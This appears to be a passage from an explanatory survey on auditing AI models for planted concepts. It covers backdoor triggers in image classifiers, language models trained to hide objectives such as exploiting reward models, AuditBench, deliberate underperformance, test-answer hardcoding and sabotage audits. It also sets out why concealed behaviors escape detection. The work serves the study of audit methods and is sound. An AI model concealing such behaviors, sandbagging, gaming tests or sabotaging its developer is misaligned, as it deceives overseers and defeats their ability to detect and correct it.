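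New sentences generated around these representatives got the expected label 92% of the time, averaged over five classifiers. The method had more trouble naming the concepts. It correctly named "joy" and "anger" for an emotion classifier, but it summarized legitimate email as "brightness, cleanliness" and attempts to make a chatbot break its rules as "fulfillment, prerequisites". An auditor can therefore have examples that reliably trigger a label without knowing what the label means.

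A hosted model can also change during the search. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a fault that had impaired how both models understood images. It advised customers to rerun their evaluations. An auditor whose search ran from the first day to the fifth would have compared descriptions scored before the fix with descriptions scored after it. Scoring the same reference pictures throughout the search would probably have revealed the change.

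## Audits of models with a concept planted in advance

The UNBOX searches showed that water can trigger a classifier's "snorkel" category. But nobody has a complete list of what triggers it, so nobody knows what the searches missed. Physiologists have the same problem with neurons. AI researchers can avoid it by training a concept into a model and asking auditors who don't know the concept to find it. Since the researchers know the answer, they can count how often the auditors succeed and how often they fail.

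### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet50 classifier. Each trigger is a visible property that makes the classifier give a particular wrong label. The researchers changed the labels of a few training images, added the trigger where necessary, and trained the classifier for two more passes through the data. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

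| Kind of trigger | Examples | Images changed per trigger | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog", clownfish → "albatross" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object in an ordinary photograph | Fork → "cicada", apple → "bucket" | 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles worked only in pictures of one category. For example, a green star produced the label "orangutan" only in a picture of a wallet. The object triggers are the most realistic, because the researchers changed only the labels, not the photographs. The classifier learned to associate forks with cicadas much as any classifier trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food.

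Casper and colleagues then compared nine ways of synthesizing images that might reveal a trigger:

- Four methods searched for images that strongly activate the wrong category's score, or inner neurons that contribute to it.
- A method called TABOR tried to reconstruct a small trigger directly.
- Three methods made patches that produce the wrong label when pasted into photographs. They adjusted the patch's pixels, a generator's code or the generator itself.
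- A method called SNAFUE looked for natural pictures that affect the classifier as the synthetic patches do, then kept the ones that fooled it best.

All nine methods needed the classifier's gradients, and SNAFUE also needed the classifier's inner activations, so an auditor limited to queries couldn't run any of them as published. The search over a generator's code would be the easiest to adapt, since CMA-ES can replace the gradient, but the comparison doesn't show how well that would work.

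For each method, 100 people viewed its images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people averaged no more than 50% with any method. They did best with the patches made with a generator, with SNAFUE, and with one of the searches on the category score. No method reliably revealed the styles. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together and did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant. Images for the category score helped people more than images for inner neurons, which is encouraging for an auditor who sees only the score. But a real auditor wouldn't have a list of eight options that includes the answer.

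#### A spoon that triggers "lawn mower"

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition the next year that included a test without such a list. The classifier also contained four secret triggers, all objects, and entrants could use any means to guess them. One was a spoon, which made the classifier output "lawn mower" in 24% of cases. All five entries found the spoon, and two found all four triggers. In the part that used the original 12 triggers, one entry beat the earlier record of 49%, but the style triggers remained hard to find.

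The two entries that found every secret trigger both compared the altered classifier with an ordinary one. One entry ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the altered classifier was to them, and the other used differences in which categories the two classifiers confused. An auditor can also query a public classifier for comparison, but that classifier will differ from the audited model in many ways unrelated to a trigger.

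In another entry, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, maximizing a category's score tended to bring out strong features the classifier had learned from ordinary photographs, and these obscured the trigger. Any search for high scores will have this problem. Two other entries penalized patches that resembled the target category, and an auditor could do the same with their own classifier.

Most of the effort goes into coming up with the right hypothesis. Once someone thinks of spoons, checking takes few queries. At a success rate of 24%, 11 photographs containing a spoon give a 95% chance that the model will label at least one "lawn mower".

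### A language model with a hidden objective

A language model's input and response are both text, and auditors often look for a disposition, such as flattering the user. They can ask the model about it directly, so researchers who plant a disposition often train the model not to disclose it when asked.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This is only one failure, and the teams may also have differed in skill.

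To repeat the test many times, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents. An agent with access to chat, the model's inner activations and the training data solved the game in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42%. The activations and a search tool for the training data were key to success. In one run, an agent used the activations to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

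Another agent held hundreds of parallel conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviors, though a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them. Conversation alone can therefore reveal a good deal when the behavior shows up in ordinary answers.

### AuditBench

A larger comparison gave a more favorable result for queries. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many answers. Others appear only in particular contexts. One version gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions.

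The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, using either 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that describe the behavior. They then used two forms of training to keep each version from revealing the behavior. One only showed the model evasive answers to imitate, while the other also penalized answers that revealed the behavior. With 14 behaviors, this produced 56 models.

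The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's general instructions, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each audit, it named ten possible behaviors, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
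|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and an unusual form of query, which the agent had to use by itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that shifts the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The unusual queries include having the model continue a plain text or write the user's side of a conversation. They helped only when a second model supplied many different inputs, which suggests that the agent's main difficulty was trying enough different things. The agent never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. A hosted chat service may not allow such queries, and then the chat-only figure is the better guide.

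Five of the tools read or changed inner activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the milder form of concealment. They made almost no difference when example conversations replaced the documents, and they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points under the stricter concealment. Steering towards honesty was especially harmful because it often made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

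AuditBench contradicts the earlier game less than it may seem to, because Sheshadri and colleagues tested no tool for searching training data and used a different agent from Anthropic's. They also cite *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), in which queries alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. How much an auditor loses by having only queries therefore depends on the behavior, how the model learned it and what other tools are available.

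The agent can also fail when it has the evidence. On a model that cheats at programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to the tests, one tool showed the agent features related to programming problems and the format of their inputs and outputs. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behavior. On another model, the transcripts showed enthusiasm that grew during a conversation, and the agent mistook it for sycophancy. People make the same kind of mistake when they notice the right detail in an evolved image but misinterpret it.

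### Automated search over ordinary requests

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, automated the choice of inputs. They searched for kinds of everyday request that lead a language model to break a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist". The search adjusts a description of a category, for example requests in Chinese about family roles, and scores it by

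s(c) = E[v(q, f(q))]

Here c is the category, q is a request in that category, and f(q) is the model's answer. v is a separate model's rating of how badly the answer violates the principle. E is the average over many requests, so one odd request that happens to draw a terrible answer can't give the whole category a high score.

The researchers trained one language model to propose categories and another to write requests for them, both on public collections of real user requests. This keeps the wording natural, as an image prior keeps generated pictures natural. A filter also measures whether a request openly asks for the bad behavior, so that the search favors failures that would surprise the user.

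They tried two search algorithms. The first keeps a pool of the highest-scoring requests and has a language model describe what they have in common. It then tests new requests that fit all or part of this description, along with some from random categories, and repeats. This is close to a genetic algorithm, except that a language model does the recombining. The second uses reinforcement learning to train the category-writing model to propose higher-scoring categories. In every setting tested, both found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries. The first was usually faster, especially with few queries.

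The tests covered 12 principles and seven models, including hosted ones such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Claude Opus 4.1. In one case, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce answers in which AI rules humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. In another, a request for funny names for women's academic courses produced sexist suggestions. Nobody had planted these failures, and Rahn and colleagues suspect that models pick up accidental associations when developers train them on several separate collections of examples.

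The search can find only violations of a written principle, and it will rarely try wording that real users don't use, such as a secret code phrase. It may also favor answers that the rating model misjudges, just as searching a substitute favors the substitute's errors, so an auditor has to read the answers. Because these failures were not planted, nobody knows how many others the search missed.

#### Behaviors that almost never appear

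If a request draws the behavior once in 10,000 answers, a hundred answers will almost always show nothing, and the search can't tell this request from a harmless one. A talk on the work of the research organization Transluce, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a smoother score for training a model to search for such requests. A second model proposes answers that show the behavior, and the search uses them to compute a lower limit on the behavior's probability. The simplest limit of this kind is

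log P(B | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x) − log π(y)]

where x is the request, B is the behavior, y is an answer that shows it, p is the audited model's probability for that answer and π is the proposing model's. The average E is over the proposed answers. The limit can rise from one request to the next even when the behavior has never appeared in a sampled answer. But an auditor can compute it only if the audited model returns the probability of a text that someone else wrote, and few hosted models do.

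### How planted concepts differ from learned ones

A planted concept may be easier to find than one a model picks up in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues note that planting usually creates a very strong link between trigger and response. In language models it can also leave traces that have little to do with the behavior itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues demonstrated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), using 33 models, each given extra training on a narrow subject. They ran each model on the first few words of unrelated web pages before and after this training, and the average difference in activations often pointed to the subject. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific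 details. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces.

Some planted behaviors also leak into ordinary answers. *Your model organisms might be fried* (2026), a research note from Arcadia Alignment, examined 18,584 texts from smaller AuditBench models trained with documents. About 15% mentioned the fictional model or company from the training documents. In a sample of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behavior as fact. This is roughly 3% of all the texts, so an auditor who read a hundred would very likely find the answer by chance. The main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, which may leak less. But a model that hid a behavior acquired in ordinary training would have no such documents to repeat, so auditors may be less able to find that behavior than their success on AuditBench models suggests.

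The way researchers plant a concept also affects whether the model explains its own bias. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in a small Llama model that answers medical questions. The biased versions favored rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. The training covered only the choice of answer, so any reasoning the model wrote came from its original abilities. An agent then audited 163 versions. Its success without access to activations correlated at 0.79 with how often a version mentioned the bias in its reasoning. An auditor who relies on stated reasons could therefore miss a bias that affects only the answers. Comparing the doses given when only the patient's race changes would avoid this weakness.

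*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that includes this kind of test. For each suspected trigger, a language model writes some prompts that contain it and similar prompts that don't, and the search looks for a difference between the two sets. Finding the first suspected triggers requires a reference model, but an auditor can run the paired-prompt test with queries alone.

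Researchers can make planted concepts more natural. Wang and colleagues did so by averaging the weights of the biased model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_biased

In the plotted example, the age bias appeared as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1 but became too rare at 0.6 and below. Lowering q also restored some of the medical accuracy lost in training. But more natural models were not always harder to audit. Versions with the race bias tended to reveal more about it when their medical accuracy was higher, while versions with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their chat quality.

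Planted concepts could also be harder to find than concepts a model learns by accident. The models in AuditBench are trained to conceal their planted concepts, while most accidental concepts come without such training. Skewed data, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, is a middle case, because the classifier learns a known shortcut during normal training. Nobody knows which of these cases best resembles a future model, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on models trained in many different ways.

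### What a failed search shows

A search can fail because the model hasn't learned the concept. It can also fail because the generator can't produce the trigger, because a stronger feature dominates the score, because the queries ran out, or because the auditor saw the evidence and misread it. How much a failure lowers the probability that the concept is there depends on how often the same search finds such a concept when it is present:

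P(present | not found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability before the search and d is the detection rate. The formula assumes that the search never reports a concept that isn't there. The table starts from a 50% chance that the model has a hidden behavior and uses success rates from AuditBench.

| Models and tools | Detection rate | Chance that the behavior is present after a failed search |
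|---|---|---|
| Hardest type of model, average of all tools | 22% | 44% |
| All models, chat only | 36% | 39% |
| All models, best tool | 58% | 30% |
| Easiest type of model, best tool | 87% | 12% |

These figures are too optimistic, because the AuditBench agent always names ten behaviors, even for a model with nothing planted in it. A real auditor has to decide which suspicions to report, and AuditBench doesn't measure how often that decision is right.

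An audit at Anthropic also included harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated agent to examine five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company, but not to conceal it. The audit identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that their usual audit would notice if a current Claude model were openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The test supports this, but with only three saboteurs, an audit that catches a saboteur only half the time would still catch all three one time in eight. The test also doesn't show whether the audit would catch a saboteur that hides what it is doing.

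Even thousands of tests can miss a rare behavior. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests never produce it, the auditor can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. A service that answers a million such requests could still produce it nearly a thousand times. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* makes a similar point about attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which can fail thousands of times in testing and then succeed once in a million attempts. The researchers propose estimating the probability of a harmful answer for many prompts and extrapolating from the results, instead of only counting failures.

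The limit of one in 1,000 applies to random requests, not to the 3,000 queries of a guided search, which concentrate on whatever scored well early on. To interpret a guided search that finds nothing, the auditor needs to know how often that search detects a concept that is present. For an image classifier, the auditor could plant a faint watermark in a public model and run the same search on it, with the same generator and number of queries. If the search misses the planted watermark, then finding none in the hosted model is very weak evidence that none is there. If the search finds it, the auditor can be somewhat more confident that the hosted model has no watermark of that strength. Styles and combinations of objects would need their own planted examples.
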